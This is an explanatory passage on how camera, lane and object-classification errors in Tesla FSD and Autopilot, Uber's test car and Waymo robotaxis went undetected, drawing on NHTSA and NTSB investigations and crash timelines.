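The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. FSD is a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added an error detector that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, rather than when FSD's output is wrong, and then warn the driver.

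NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in these FSD again detected nothing or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

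When a network misses a vehicle, the error is hard to detect from its output alone, because an empty road is a plausible output. Either the detector has to recognise the glare or dust, which it could do before any vehicle came close, or the car needs a second sensor to check the camera against. Radar might have revealed the error in some of these crashes, but NHTSA has not published an analysis of what radar would have detected.

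Tesla began developing an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that it would have prevented them.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In the opening document, NHTSA raises the concern that the detector fails both before and after the update. The agency also plans to examine six more recent incidents.

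The nine crashes do not show how often the detector fails, because they exclude every drive on which an alert came in time and every missed error that ended harmlessly. The list may also be incomplete, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to disclose

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for most of the figures an engineer would need to evaluate the detector. For two versions of the detector, Tesla must report the number of true alarms, false alarms, missed errors and cases where it correctly gave no alarm, along with the alarm threshold and any changes to that threshold. Tesla must also report how many of its training images show fog, glare or airborne dust. The requested monthly mileage for each driving mode would allow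 NHTSA to relate crashes to the distance driven.

The letter divides the time before a handover into separate intervals:

- from the moment an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages.

These intervals matter because a late alert can have different causes that would look the same to the driver. If the first interval is long, the detector needs better training images or a lower threshold. If the detector recognises the glare quickly but the alert still comes late, the delay is in the software that decides whether to tell the driver.

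For each crash, NHTSA asks for the class of road, the number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last alert and the impact. One of its alert categories is "non-driver facing", for alerts that the driver never receives. A detector could therefore have been right in a crash even though the driver got no warning.

In 2024, Tesla changed the message that FSD was degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers. In the experiments described earlier, drivers took over sooner when a warning included sound, so the change could plausibly have made some Tesla drivers slower to take over. It cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as frequent false alarms that drivers had learned to ignore, but its reasons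 are not public.

The agency also suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, the agency lists 15 public claims and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take over when a yellow message appears in fog.

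### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla says in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025 the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that eliminates the degradation from glare. If this works as described, it removes one cause of the errors instead of detecting them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Fog and dust would remain a problem because they block light before it reaches the camera.

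According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese news summary written with AI, Musk defends using only cameras by arguing that sensors which contradict each other confuse the software and create more risk than they remove. This argument has some force for software that has to merge two sensors' data into one picture of the road, but it is much weaker for an error detector, which uses contradictions as the sign that something is wrong. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

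Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply or ask for more time. Neither its reply nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public, and 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as open on 5 December. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pursues a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

### Braking for nothing

Tesla's cars have also made the opposite error, braking when nothing was in the way. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022 into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and closed it without requiring any action from Tesla. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June, and the agency announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

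NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents, nearly all from Tesla's own files. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency closed the case because it had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. Tesla had also released software updates in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

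A rough calculation supports the agency's view for most traffic. If a car loses 32 km/h evenly over three seconds, a vehicle behind that keeps its speed comes 13 metres closer. At 110 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind is 61 metres away and has time to react. If the gap is only half a second, the vehicle starts 15 metres away and ends up about 2 metres from the car. The lack of collisions therefore depended partly on how closely other people were following and on drivers quickly pressing the accelerator.

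Perception probably failed first, since the cars braked for obstacles that drivers could not see. An error detector might have learned to flag obstacles that appeared suddenly among shadows as possible errors. Drivers responded well without a warning because they notice sudden braking at once. They get no such cue when the car misclassifies the road but keeps the same speed.

The fall in reports is only limited evidence that the braking became less common. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so their number partly reflects public attention. Owners who have become used to the braking may also stop reporting it. The agency states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

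The braking inquiry and the visibility investigation are linked, because software that brakes for fewer shadows may also miss a real car in glare. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections. Nothing published so far shows that such a change contributed to the nine crashes. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on needless braking matched the timing of the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, so the loss of radar may have made both needless braking and missed detections more common.

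*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two later crashes, in which Model 3 cars came to a complete stop on American freeways in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. The cars were 2020 models, which the braking inquiry did not cover, and the cars in that inquiry had slowed without stopping. The system may have braked needlessly, or it may have stopped the cars by design because the drivers had not responded to warnings. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field on the operating area, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or whether the cars were inside their operational design domain.

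### Mountain View: confident in the wrong lane

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour (114 km/h). The driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate car makers, published its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

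The barrier stood at the end of a gore, the triangle of pavement between a main road and an exit. Autopilot's vision software could not keep to the correct lane, so Autopilot steered the car into the gore without alerting the driver. The forward collision warning and emergency brake did not activate because neither was designed to detect the crash cushion in front of the barrier. Autopilot detected no obstacle, so it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. The driver, who was probably playing a game on a phone, did not brake or steer.

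According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, Autopilot lost the lane lines, then followed lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the impact, it detected a "high-confidence" line again, when the car was almost centred between the two lines of the gore. A detector based on confidence would not have raised an alarm at that moment. It could have raised one earlier, when the lines disappeared, but worn markings cause the same loss on many ordinary roads, so the detector would need a filter to limit false alarms.

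The width of the supposed lane was better evidence. The gore was 192 metres long and widened to 5.3 metres at the crash cushion. If it widened evenly, its lines were a little over two metres apart when Autopilot's confidence recovered, far narrower than a freeway lane, and the gap was growing by almost a metre every second. Advani's monitor of lane maps, described earlier, uses constant width as one of its signals. A road-type classifier would not have helped, because "motorway" was the correct class all the way to the barrier.

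Even a good alarm would have had to sound early. At 114 km/h, the car needed about 84 metres to stop with firm braking. An alarm at the tip of the gore would have left the driver 3.4 seconds to take over, enough for the average driver holding a device. An alarm 3.5 seconds before impact would have left about one second to take over, although steering back into the lane might still have avoided the barrier.

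Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same area on earlier trips, and that car data showed the driver had corrected it. A predictor that learned from such corrections could have marked the junction as dangerous and warned the driver well before the car reached it. Learning to recognise particular places makes Kuhn's test of disengagements hard to interpret, but it would help here.

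Nobody can know whether a warning would have made the driver look up from the phone. The death also had causes unrelated to warnings. A crash 11 days earlier had wrecked the crash cushion, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it. The board also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. A road-type classifier could help restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, but it would have permitted Autopilot on this highway.

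### Tempe: an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself under the supervision of a safety driver. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crossing. The timeline combines the NTSB's findings with *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

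| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The safety driver looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 s | The system first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | It plans to swerve around what it takes for a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | It determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The safety driver looks up |
| About 0.2 s | The system alerts the safety driver |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver starts to steer |

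The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier movements and so failed to recognise that she was walking into the car's path. A check against earlier frames could have caught this error, because a real object does not change from a vehicle into a bicyclist.

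The check would have had to trigger the alarm within 1.2 seconds of the first detection, at least 4.4 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), the car needed 34 metres to stop with firm braking, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds at that speed, and the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds. Allowing the car to brake by itself would have given the check considerably more time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

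Uber's engineers had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brake while their system was driving, and had designed that system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash. The car was travelling at about 64 km/h and hit at 63. Immediate firm braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the collision speed to about 28 km/h. According to *Blind Spot*, the developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because these were erratic. They dealt with false alarms by relying on the operator, who then had only a fifth of a second to respond.

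The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The driver was streaming a television show and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. The board called this a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for rarely checking on its safety drivers and for cutting their number from two to one per car. The classification, the alert and the driver's response all failed. The investigation cannot show how many needless alarms a check for changes in an object's class would have raised on ordinary drives, where distant objects may often change class without posing any danger.

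### Waymo: no driver to warn

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so the car itself has to respond when it leaves the conditions it can handle. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic.

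California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause was the second of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

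The cars evidently did not treat the closure as off limits, but the public accounts do not explain why. The software may have missed the cones, detected them but misjudged which side was open, or followed a map that still showed an open lane. It is also unclear whether a remote worker received any question from the cars. These possibilities call for different remedies. A roadworks detector like the one Subramanian and colleagues built could help if the software missed the cones, but it would add little if the software detected them and planned the wrong path.

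The traffic break is even harder for an error detector. The road is a motorway, the map is correct, the camera has a clear view, and the road surface is unchanged. Only the behaviour of the police car and the vehicles around it shows that normal driving is no longer allowed. A detector would need a rule for that behaviour or training examples of it.

The three cars that entered the same closure also illustrate how errors cluster in a fleet that shares the same software. But if the company learns of the first car's mistake quickly, it can protect the rest of the fleet by closing that stretch of road to them, even if no onboard detector has raised an alarm. The time between the three entries is not public, so it is unclear whether this could have worked on 5 November.

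While the restriction lasts, Waymo will continue to test on freeways with trained specialists in its cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). To resume driverless operation in California, it must show the department that its corrective measures work. A few uneventful weeks would be weak evidence, because each car rarely meets a closure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would need to approach about 3,000 closures without entering any.
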